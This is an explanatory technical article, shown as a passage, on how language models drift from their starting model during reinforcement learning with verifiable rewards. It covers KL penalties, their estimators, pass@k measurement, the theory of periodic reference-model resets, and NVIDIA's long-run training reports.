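# Drift from the starting model in long reinforcement-learning runs, and resetting the reference model

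## What the training optimises and how drift is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and programming exercises. The model writes several answers to each question, and the program marks them. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The method became prominent in 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to build its reasoning model R1.

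During a reinforcement-learning run, the model drifts from its starting point. Many recipes penalise this drift, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Over a long run, the penalty may also hold back learning, so some developers dropped it. Others kept it but occasionally replace the frozen copy with a newer one, which is called a reference reset. Researchers disagree about how much the penalty matters and whether long training lets a model solve anything its starting model could not. Much of this disagreement depends on measurements that are easy to misread.

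### From marked answers to an objective

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, and a *rollout* is one response sampled from it. The reward is often simple. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) define it as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. In its technical report *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA gave partial credit for code, equal to the fraction of test cases passed.

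Most of the runs that matter here use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or a variant of it. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large network to predict how well a response will score. GRPO saves that expense by comparing responses to the same question with one another. It samples a group of G responses, collects their rewards, and gives response i the *advantage*

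$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets +3.87, so a rare success has more weight in the update. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

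Every token of a response carries that response's advantage. The training then adjusts the policy to maximise

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat{D}_{i,t}\Big]$$

averaged over questions, where |o_i| is the length of response i in tokens. The *probability ratio* ρ is the token's probability under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. It starts at 1 and moves as the policy learns from the batch. Clipping removes the incentive to move it too far. NVIDIA set the lower margin to 0.2 and the upper to 0.4, so a token that had probability 0.10 at sampling time earns nothing more above 0.14 if its response was correct, and nothing more below 0.08 if its response was wrong. The last term is the KL penalty: an estimate D̂ of the policy's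 divergence from the reference model, weighted by a coefficient β. That coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.0001 at NVIDIA.

### Two comparison models

The objective compares the policy with two other models, and readers often run them together.

| | Recent policy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | The policy as it stood when it generated the current batch | A frozen copy, at first of the starting model |
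| Where it enters | The probability ratio and clipping | The KL penalty |
| When it changes | At every sampling round | Never, or at a reset |
| What it restrains | Movement within one round | Movement since the copy |

Clipping doesn't limit long-run drift, because it compares the policy with the one that generated the current round's samples, and that policy changes every round. Even if the upper margin of 0.4 kept a token's probability from rising by more than 40% in any round, fourteen rounds could still raise it from one in a thousand to more than one in ten. When a recipe makes only one update per sampling round, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is still 1 at the time of the update, so clipping has no effect.

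Published descriptions can blur the distinction between the reference model and the policy that generated the rollouts. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, describes clipping as a limit on deviation from "the reference policy". *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a KL penalty in its GRPO baseline but measures it from the policy that generated the rollouts, because its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference. Resetting the reference model predates the long runs that made it known. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* already copies the policy into the reference model at the start of each outer iteration.

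### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions P and Q is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose a problem can be solved by two methods, A and B. The starting model uses each half the time, and after some training the policy uses A 90% of the time and B 10%. The divergence of the policy from the starting model is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, where the nat is the unit for divergences calculated with natural logarithms.

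Swapping the two models gives 0.51 nats instead, and the gap widens as training goes on. When the policy uses method A 99% of the time, the divergence is 0.64 nats with the policy first and 1.61 nats with the starting model first. If the policy stops using method B entirely, the first figure reaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats, and the second becomes infinite.

RLVR penalties normally use reverse KL, which puts the policy first. This is convenient because the average runs over responses that the policy itself generates, but it penalises forgetting only lightly. Dropping a method that the starting model used half the time adds at most 0.69 nats, while always giving a response that the starting model gave once in a thousand tries adds 6.9. A low KL therefore does not show that the policy can still do everything it could do before.

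The KL figure also depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. The divergence over whole responses is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so 0.002 nats per token over 5,000 tokens makes 10 nats per response. GRPO's objective averages over tokens, while the sample code in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training language models sums over them. Both are legitimate, but a "KL of 0.1" is hard to interpret without knowing which was used. Response length often changes during reasoning runs, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. The choice also affects learning. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives that a per-response penalty on each token includes the divergence at every later token, whereas a per-token penalty includes only the divergence at that token.

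### Estimating it from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so trainers estimate the divergence from rollouts. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that most of this work still relies on, compared three formulas. Write r for the probability of the sampled token under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. (This r is a different ratio from the one in clipping, and has nothing to do with rewards.) Then

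- k1 = −ln r
- k2 = ½ (ln r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the two-method example, with the policy at 90/10 and the reference at 50/50, they come out as follows.

| Sampled method | Chance under the policy | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.1 | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average | | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

k1 and k3 average to the true value. k2 does not, although it comes close when the two distributions are nearly equal. k1 is negative for some samples, which a true divergence never is, and it is noisy: in a test by Schulman with two nearly identical bell curves, its standard deviation was 20 times the quantity it was estimating, against 1.4 times for k3. GRPO uses k3. Its weak spot is that r enters without a logarithm, so a token that the policy has made far rarer than the reference model did can, if sampled, make the penalty spike.

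An estimator that is right on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction, because training uses the gradient of the penalty, which depends on whether the code puts the estimate in the reward or in the loss. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) analysed four arrangements in *A Comedy of Estimators* and used them to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Only k1 subtracted from the reward gave an unbiased gradient for the per-response divergence. k1 placed directly in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and some of those runs became unstable. k3 in the reward led to collapse. k3 in the loss, which is GRPO's arrangement, was biased but trained stably. Two papers that both report using a KL penalty may therefore not have tested the same thing.

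### What a logged curve shows

The "kl" curve in a training log is an estimate of this kind, averaged over current rollouts on the training questions. It measures the policy's distance from the current reference model. While the reference is still the starting model, that distance is the drift. A reset makes the reference identical to the policy, so the curve restarts from zero, however far the policy has drifted from the starting model.

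Adding up the divergences measured between resets does not give the total divergence from the starting model. Suppose the policy in the example goes from 50% to 90% method A, the reference is reset, and the policy then goes to 99%. The logged divergences are 0.37 and 0.07 nats, which sum to 0.44, but the actual divergence from the starting model is 0.64. If a policy moved away and then came back, the sum would be too high. The only sound way to measure drift across resets is to keep the starting checkpoint and score fresh rollouts from the current policy under it.

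According to its documentation, Swift, another training library, logs the KL only when β is not zero, so the runs with the most freedom to drift may leave no record of it. This is only a software default, and the KL can still be measured in runs without a penalty. Lambert plots it for a GRPO run with β at zero on the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, where the KL rises and then fluctuates over about a million episodes while the reward climbs.

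Logs often include *entropy* as well, which measures how spread out the policy's predictions are. For a distribution p it is −Σ p ln p, which gives 0.69 nats at 50/50, 0.33 at 90/10 and 0.06 at 99/1. The calculation doesn't use the reference model, so a reset doesn't change what entropy measures. Entropy can't replace KL, because a policy that went from 90/10 to 10/90 would have the same entropy as before but a KL of 1.76 nats from where it began. Entropy matters to GRPO because the advantages come from differences within a group. In *entropy collapse*, the distribution becomes so narrow that the group's 16 responses are nearly the same and sampling no longer explores. *Scaling Up RL* found that sampling at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities, only delayed the decline in entropy.

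### Steps and updates

Run lengths are hard to compare because "step" has no fixed meaning. At NVIDIA, a step is one round of sampling and learning. The batch holds 256 questions and the mini-batch 64, so each step contains four gradient updates. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) count each gradient update as a step. The table compares 2,000 steps at NVIDIA's settings with the full run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

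| | NVIDIA settings | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Steps, as each source counts them | 2,000 | 10,400 |
| Updates per sampling round | 4 | 16 |
| Sampling rounds | 2,000 | 650 |
| Gradient updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Responses per round | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Responses in total | 8.2 million | 5.3 million |

The DeepSeek run is five times as long as the other run in reported training steps, but it generated fewer responses. Guo and colleagues also replaced the reference model every 400 steps, or every 25 sampling rounds by their count.

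Even a single source can use the word "steps" loosely. *Scaling Up RL* describes stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps" in its introduction, but the whole project took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or some 500 hours. The phrase can hardly mean sampling rounds, because 200,000 rounds of 4,096 long responses would have had only about nine seconds each.

### Pass@k and the reasoning boundary

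Drift measures only how far a model has moved from the starting model, so what it can do is usually measured separately with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses to a problem is correct. If a single response succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 1%, pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. When p is 0.1%, it is about 23%. Training that reduced p from 1% to 0.1% on a problem would therefore lower pass@1 by less than one percentage point and pass@256 by about seventy.

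The true p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore sample n responses, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem before averaging. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k responses, drawn from the n, that contain no correct one. Putting the observed rate c/n straight into the simpler formula gives too low an answer on average. With one success in 200 samples, the estimator puts pass@100 at 50%, and the shortcut says 39%.

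Two models' pass@k curves can cross because a benchmark score is the mean over problems. Suppose a trained model solves one problem 90% of the time and another never, while its base model solves them 20% and 1% of the time. The trained model scores higher at pass@1, 45% to about 10%, but lower at pass@256, 50% to 96%. Such crossings depend on the problems a base model solves only rarely. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) puts problems with a success rate below 10% but a pass@256 above 40% in a separate category. A pass@256 above 40% corresponds to a success rate above roughly 0.2%.

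The *reasoning boundary* of a model is the set of problems it solves at least once within some large, stated number of samples. The number matters because, with enough samples, a model can reach correct answers by luck. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would "solve" 64% of the problems given 1,024 samples each (pass@1024). *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) criticises the measure for this reason. Yue and colleagues addressed the concern by checking the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard AIME problems. They found at least one sound derivation in five of the six clear cases for the base model and four of six for the trained model, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small. Lucky answers are much less of a concern for code, because a program seldom passes a full set of tests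 by accident.

Sampling temperature also affects the result. For one model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so comparing the two models at one fixed temperature may favour one of them.

### Two kinds of starting model

Some runs start from a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned on worked answers. This is commonly called "zero RL", the term used in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example. Other runs start from a model that has already learned to reason at length. NVIDIA's starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, is a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning text generated by R1.

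The choice of starting model affects both whether to penalise movement and how to interpret gains in capability. A pretrained model has to change a good deal just to produce long, orderly reasoning, so a penalty may obstruct useful change. The reason *Scaling Up RL* gives for keeping the penalty, which others had dropped, is that its starting model could already reason coherently. The meaning of "beyond the base model" also depends on the checkpoint. If NVIDIA's model solves a problem that the distilled checkpoint does not, it has improved on a model that had already absorbed R1's reasoning. When a zero-RL model solves a problem that its pretrained parent does not, the gain may reflect only habits that distillation would have supplied.

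## Theory: what a fixed reference allows and what a reset changes

With a fixed reference model, the KL penalty limits how often the trained model can be right, and a reset raises that limit. A short calculation shows both, treating a whole response as one choice and assuming that training can give each response any probability. Real networks are more constrained, and much of what follows depends on that difference.

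### The best policy under a fixed reference

For a single question, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the policy that maximises it, take each response's reference probability, multiply it by exp(r/β), and divide by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

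$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving this for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Put that into J, and the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\*, the reweighted reference, is the best policy.

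With a 0/1 reward, the reweighting multiplies the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by exp(1/β). When β = 0.5, this factor is 7.4. If the starting model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, the best policy answers it correctly 6.9% of the time. More training can't improve on that, because any further gain in reward would be smaller than the increase in the penalty.

Real recipes use far smaller coefficients. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which makes the factor about 72 billion, enough to raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to 98.6%. NVIDIA uses 0.0001, which makes the factor exp(10,000). GRPO also divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most 0.5 for 0/1 rewards, and this weakens the penalty further. By this calculation, neither penalty should stop training from making likely anything that the starting model has a realistic chance of doing. If one does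 in practice, the cause must be how training gets to the optimum or how the code estimates the divergence.

The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers. If the starting model gives one correct solution ten times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, at any β. But small differences in reward become large differences in probability when β is small. At β = 0.04, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a response's probability relative to another's by 12. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* therefore argues that with a weak penalty, the objective itself leads to a loss of diversity, whichever algorithm is used to optimise it.

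### Rounds with a reset after each

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what happens if each round of training reaches its optimum exactly and the resulting policy then becomes the next reference. Every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so after T rounds

$$\pi_T(y)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y)\,e^{T\,r(y)/\beta}$$

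where π₀ is the starting model. This is the optimum of a single round with coefficient β/T. In the example with β = 0.5 and an initial success rate of 1%, the rounds go as follows.

| After round | Correct answers | KL from starting model (nats) | KL from that round's reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | |
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 35.5% | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 80.3% | 3.20 | 0.42 |
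| 4 | 96.8% | 4.32 | 0.12 |

In each round, the policy moves at most 0.42 nats from that round's reference, and the distances for the first three rounds add up to 0.84 nats. But after those three rounds, the policy is 3.20 nats from the starting model.

In theory, one long round with a fixed reference and β = 0.167 would reach the same 80.3% as three rounds at β = 0.5 with the reference reset between rounds, so resets would be unnecessary. Any advantage they have must come from how training reaches that result.

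Perfect reward in the example needs only finite drift. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, a policy that is always right and keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers has a KL divergence of ln(100), or about 4.61 nats, from the starting model. For a starting success rate of one in a million, the figure is 13.8 nats, which is under 0.003 nats per token over a 5,000-token response. A real policy can drift much further, for instance by settling on one wording of a solution that the starting model would have phrased in thousands of ways. This extra drift doesn't increase reward, so a high KL is poor evidence that a model has learned a lot.

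### Answers the starting model never gives

If the starting model has zero probability of answering a question correctly, so does the optimum, because multiplying zero by exp(1/β) still gives zero. Resets don't help, because each new reference also gives correct answers zero probability. In *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025) use this property of reverse KL to explain why RL-trained models lose their lead over their base models when both get many attempts. They propose putting the reference first in the divergence (forward KL) and adding an entropy bonus. They prove that the optimum can then give positive probability to responses that the reference never produces.

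That changes the optimum, but the policy still has to sample the answer during training. Deng and colleagues draw their training responses from the policy, so a response with zero probability never appears and is never rewarded. Removing the penalty doesn't change this. The limit comes from training only on the policy's own samples, and reverse KL is at most a second cause.

Responses rarely have a probability of exactly zero. The softmax function that converts a language model's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, so every response is possible unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens. In practice, it matters whether a correct response ever appears during training. NVIDIA's settings produce 8.2 million responses in 2,000 steps. Even if all of them were attempts at one question with a success rate of one in a billion, the chance of getting at least one correct answer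 would be under 1%.

Training on other questions can change that success rate, because the model uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose a hard problem needs two steps, each of which the starting model takes once in a thousand tries, so it takes both once in a million. Easier problems that need only one of the steps will reward that step often enough for the model to learn it. If training on them raises the probability of each step to one in two, and this carries over to the hard problem, its success rate becomes one in four without the model ever being rewarded on it. The reweighting formula, applied to the hard problem alone, would have predicted no change until the model solved it once. Because the parameters are shared, gains on one kind of question can also lower the success rate on another.

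*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of such sharing between questions. Each question and response is described by a fixed list of features taken from the pretrained model, and training adjusts one set of weights on those features. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of the same features. Moving the weights in a single direction then carries out the ideal reweighting on every question at once, including questions outside the training set. The assumption about the reward is generous, because it means that the pretrained model already represents what makes an answer correct. Still, the analysis shows that the zero-stays-zero argument limits what a model can learn about a question from that question's own rewards, but leaves open what it can learn from other questions.

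The results of Deng and colleagues fit this reading. On AIME problems where the base model scored zero at pass@1024, their baseline, ordinary GRPO with reverse KL, reached a pass@1024 of between 12.5% and 25%. A hard zero can't explain this gain, so either the base model had a small chance of solving these problems that 1,024 samples missed, or training on other problems supplied what was lacking.

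### When the rounds are imperfect

No real round reaches its optimum, so Zhang and Zhang also bound how much worse the result can be when a round falls short. They compare a single response from the trained model with best-of-K, the best of K responses drawn from the starting model.

One guarantee applies to a mixture that draws each response from the policy produced by a randomly chosen round. Its average reward falls short of best-of-K by at most β ln K / T, plus a term that grows with the square root of the average fitting error. The first part is the remaining pull toward the starting model, and it shrinks with each reset. The proof assumes that no response is more than a fixed number of times likelier under a round's policy, or under best-of-K, than under the policy that generated the data. It also assumes that the reward minus the penalty varies only within a fixed range across responses.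 The bound covers the worst case and is loose. With β = 0.5 and K = 100, the first part takes 24 rounds to fall below 0.1, while in the worked example, three exact rounds are enough to overtake best-of-100, which succeeds 63% of the time.

Developers normally deploy the last policy, though, rather than a mixture. For the last policy, the guarantee multiplies the fitting error by the square of the number of rounds at a given β, so in the simplest version of the theorem, a run with twice as many resets needs fits four times as accurate to keep the same bound. This growth is slower than exponential, but the theorem's conditions are strict. Rewards must be 0 or 1, each round needs fresh questions, every token's log-probability must stay within 1/β of the reference, and β must be at least 2H + 1, where H is the maximum response length in tokens. The 2,048-token limit in Zhang and Zhang's experiments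 would require a β of at least 4,097, but they trained with 0.01. At the theorem's smallest β, getting within 0.1 of best-of-8 would take about 25,000 resets, while their runs were long enough for only 50. They acknowledge that the theorem's settings need not match those that work best, and their experiment comparing resets with a fixed reference has to be judged without the theorem's support.

The composition rule has had one direct test. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on two tasks in which it repeatedly picks the next step from a short menu, with 8 possible states in one task and 12 in the other. They ran eight rounds with a new reference between rounds. With so few options, they could count how often the model chose each one and compare the counts with the reweighting formula. Predicted and measured changes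 in the choice probabilities correlated fairly well, at 0.76 and 0.89, but the measured changes were smaller than predicted. The measured distributions matched a coefficient 3.0 to 3.5 times larger than the ideal β/T, so eight real rounds changed the model about as much as between two and three exact rounds would. Song and Zhu estimated that factor from the same runs, so this is a better test of the direction of the changes than of their speed. Picking from a menu is also very different from writing a 5,000-token proof.

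### Coverage collapse

Huang and colleagues argue that the route matters. They define a policy's *coverage* as the number of samples it needs, on average, to produce a best-scoring response. The starting model's coverage determines how much sampling best-of-K needs, and ideally training would need no more.

Plain policy-gradient training can provably take far longer. The proof constructs a single question on which the starting model needs at most six samples, and it uses exact gradients, so noise doesn't cause the slowdown. The average reward rises steadily while the probability of the best response falls to nearly zero. The run then plateaus for a time that grows exponentially in 1/√ε, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak to let the policy get within ε of the maximum reward, and a weak penalty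 starts to pull the policy back only when the probability of the best response is already close to zero.

Reward can rise while the best response becomes less likely. Suppose the best response, worth 1, has probability 17%, a near miss, worth 0.9, has 50%, and the remaining 33% is spread thinly over many worthless responses. The average reward is then 0.62. A gradient step raises each response's score in proportion to its probability times its margin over the average, which is 0.17 × 0.38, or 0.065, for the best response and 0.50 × 0.28, or 0.14, for the near miss. The near miss's score rises so much faster that the best response's probability falls slightly. The reweighted optimum instead raises that probability, from 17% to 27% at β = 0.5.

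Under a strong penalty, the optimum lies close to the reference, and gradient ascent can reach it before coverage decays. A reset then makes the policy the new reference, so the next optimum is also close. Huang and colleagues prove that if every round ends near enough to its own optimum, the final shortfall is at most β ln(2C)/T, where C is the starting model's coverage. They also prove that on most questions the policy stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best response throughout the run. For their feature-based policies, the number of gradient steps then grows only as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation on a version of the hard question, resetting every 100 steps eliminates the plateau.

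How far this carries over to RLVR is less certain. With one question and a 0/1 reward, coverage can't collapse while reward rises, because the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer. The argument applies only with partial credit, such as NVIDIA's reward for the fraction of tests passed, or with many questions trained on shared parameters, where success on some can hide decline on others. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice, but their proof covers only the single constructed question.

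Each round must also end very close to its optimum. For a starting success rate of 1% and ten rounds, it must end within about 0.0000005 nats, and the coverage guarantee then holds for at least 72% of questions. The positive results also use a strong penalty. In the PPO-style algorithm for feature-based policies, β is at least as large as the largest possible reward. When β is 0.04 or 0.0001, one round's optimum is already almost perfect and far from the reference, so resets don't keep each stage local in the way the theorem requires.

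The analysis gives the KL penalty and clipping different roles, though recipes often treat them as substitutes. The penalty determines how far away each round's target is. Clipping limits how much data a round needs when probability ratios become large, but it doesn't provide the same control over the target. A recipe can also include resets without an explicit KL term. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 by fitting the log ratio between the new policy and the latest reference to the reward, and Huang and colleagues show that this has the effect of a penalty with regular resets.

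### How a coefficient of 0.0001 can still dominate

Huang and colleagues cite NVIDIA researchers' observation that the penalty for drifting from a fixed reference can come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates. This looks impossible under the ideal calculation, because at β = 0.0001 even a drift of 1,000 nats per response reduces the reward by only 0.1.

The estimator is a possible explanation. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.1 and training has pushed the policy's probability down to 0.000001. The policy still samples the token about once in a million tries. When it does, the ratio r of reference to policy probability is 100,000, and k3 is nearly the same. Training multiplies the estimate by β, but the gradient determines how the policy changes, so the last column of the table gives the resulting push on the token's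 log-probability.

| Estimator | Value | Value × 0.0001 | Upward push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| k3 | about 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| k2 | 66 | 0.0066 | 0.0012 |
| k2 with the log ratio limited to ±10 | 50 | 0.005 | none, if the gradient passes through the limit |

By comparison, an advantage in a group of 16 responses was at most 3.87. At this one token, the penalty outweighs any reward signal and pushes toward restoring a behavior that training had removed. The response contains thousands of other tokens, but the policy gave many of them a probability near 1, so these have little effect on the parameters.

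The estimate is still right on average. An event with a one-in-a-million chance and a value of 100,000 contributes an average of 0.1 before weighting, and a negligible amount after it. But when the event occurs, the full 100,000 arrives at once. One sampling round at NVIDIA's settings has 4,096 responses, or some 20 million tokens at 5,000 each. If one position in a hundred has such an abandoned token available, the policy will sample one about every five rounds. The opposite case is harmless, since a token that has risen from 0.000001 to 0.1 gives a k3 of only 10.5. So k3 penalizes tokens lightly when they have become more likely, but can penalize them heavily when they have become much less likely. A reset brings every ratio back to 1, and the extreme values have to build up again.

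Experimental results differ on how often this causes trouble. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports severe instability and gradient spikes with k3 and steady training with k2 in diffusion language models, which don't generate text one token at a time. Shah and colleagues, however, found that training with GRPO's arrangement was stable on ordinary language models.

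Even without spikes, combining k3 in the loss with a reward leads to a policy other than the intended one, as *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows. If the policy being updated is the one that produced the samples, k3's average gradient is that of forward KL. In that case, if a one-token answer has a starting success rate of 1% and we ignore GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the best success rate at β = 0.5 is 51%, compared with 6.9% under true reverse KL. At β = 0.04, it is 96%, compared with practically 100%. The composition of rounds at β/T therefore doesn't describe GRPO's usual penalty exactly, even in the ideal case.

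Two papers describe better-behaved alternatives. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that k2 gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, and describes an option in the training library verl that logs k3's value but uses k2's gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* corrects k3 by multiplying it by a probability ratio that equals 1 but still contributes to the gradient. The push on the example token then depends on the natural logarithm of 100,000 (about 11.5), and weighting makes it tiny.

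NVIDIA's later recipe, in *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, uses k2 and limits the log ratio to between −10 and 10, so no token can add more than 50 before weighting. This rules out spikes like the one in the example. NVIDIA still reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL jumped or validation scores stalled. Exploding estimates can't be the only reason for those resets, unless NVIDIA simply kept the resets from the earlier recipe.

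## Reports from long training runs

NVIDIA has published a series of accounts of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps, and people usually cite them as evidence that resets work. They are best read as case reports, because each follows one model while its developers change the training setup, usually without a control run.

### NVIDIA's eight stages

The run in *Scaling Up RL* (July 2025) trained the distilled Qwen model on 136,000 questions: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in programming and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. It took 16,000 GPU-hours, with a KL coefficient of 0.0001 and a constant learning rate of 0.000002.

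NVIDIA sampled at a high temperature, 1.2, and also tried 0.6 in the first and seventh stages. In the first stage, 0.6 gave better rewards initially, but then both the reward and the AIME score fell. At 1.2, the reward started lower but rose steadily and passed the reward at 0.6. The higher temperature also did better in the seventh stage.

NVIDIA decided on the eight stages as training went on. It monitored the KL, entropy, response length and validation scores, and intervened when something looked wrong.

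| Run | New in this stage | Hard resets reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four task types, 8,000-token window, 16 responses per question | | Responses shortened, then lengthened as scores rose; unstable towards the end |
| 2 | Nothing | One | Scores kept improving at a steady response length |
| 3 | Instruction-following data | | Responses suddenly lengthened as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
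| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that don't end properly | | Responses shortened a little; scores levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per question | Two | Responses lengthened and scores rose |
| 8 | 16,000-token window, back to 16 responses | | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

Run 2 is the most informative stage because the reset was NVIDIA's only change. NVIDIA also continued Run 1 without a reset, and the validation score on Codeforces, a set of competitive-programming problems, dropped sharply. The continuation with the reset did better.

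That is some evidence for the hard reset, but it comes from a single pair of runs. A hard reset both replaces the reference model and clears the optimiser state, and either could have helped. *Scaling Up RL* also does not specify which checkpoint Run 2 resumed from. If that checkpoint was from before the drop, some of the recovery came from going back to it.

The timing of the resets also makes it hard to tell whether they helped. NVIDIA reset the reference model when validation scores had fallen or stalled, and noisy scores tend to improve after a bad stretch even without a reset. To isolate the effect of resetting, NVIDIA would have had to reset some runs at random times, or continue several runs with falling or stalled scores without a reset and see how many recovered.

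The later resets are even harder to interpret. In Runs 6 and 7, NVIDIA doubled the number of responses per question and performed two hard resets. More responses help even without a reset. If the model solves a question 2% of the time, 16 responses have a 28% chance of including a correct one to learn from, and 32 have a 48% chance. The improvement in those stages could have come from the extra responses, the resets or both.

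NVIDIA reports that in other stretches the KL spiked while scores levelled off. *Scaling Up RL* plots the KL for each run but gives no values, so the size of the spikes is unclear. After the first reset, the curve no longer shows drift from the starting model. Some spikes may also come from the k3 estimator rather than from a large overall change in the model.

By the end of training, the average score had risen by 13.9 points in coding and 54.8 in logic puzzles, though some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. *Scaling Up RL* gives two different figures for the other three areas.

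| Area | Gain in the introduction | Gain in the results section |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Science | 25.1 | 25.9 |
| Instruction following | 18.1 | 22.0 |

None of these discrepancies changes the overall conclusion. A bigger concern is that the validation set came from the evaluation benchmarks, including AIME 2024, Codeforces, and the science and instruction-following tests. NVIDIA therefore decided when to stop, reset or change the recipe partly by looking at scores it would later report. This probably inflated the final scores somewhat, though it can hardly explain gains this large.

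### Resets on a schedule

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced ProRL v2, the next version of NVIDIA's prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), on 11 August 2025. Instead of judging when to reset the reference model, they reset it every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner at signs of trouble. Unlike in the previous version, they did not clear the optimiser state with each reset. The announcement gives no reason for this change and does not compare it with clearing the state.

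The model trained for more than 3,000 steps in total, but ProRL v2 covers only the last part. NVIDIA labels the earlier checkpoint as 2,000 steps. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of a much simpler recipe, puts the first phase at 2,450 steps and the second at another 1,000. On the published schedule, 1,000 steps would include two to five resets. DeepSeek reset R1-Zero's reference model every 25 sampling rounds, which is 8 to 20 times as often if a ProRL v2 step is also one sampling round.

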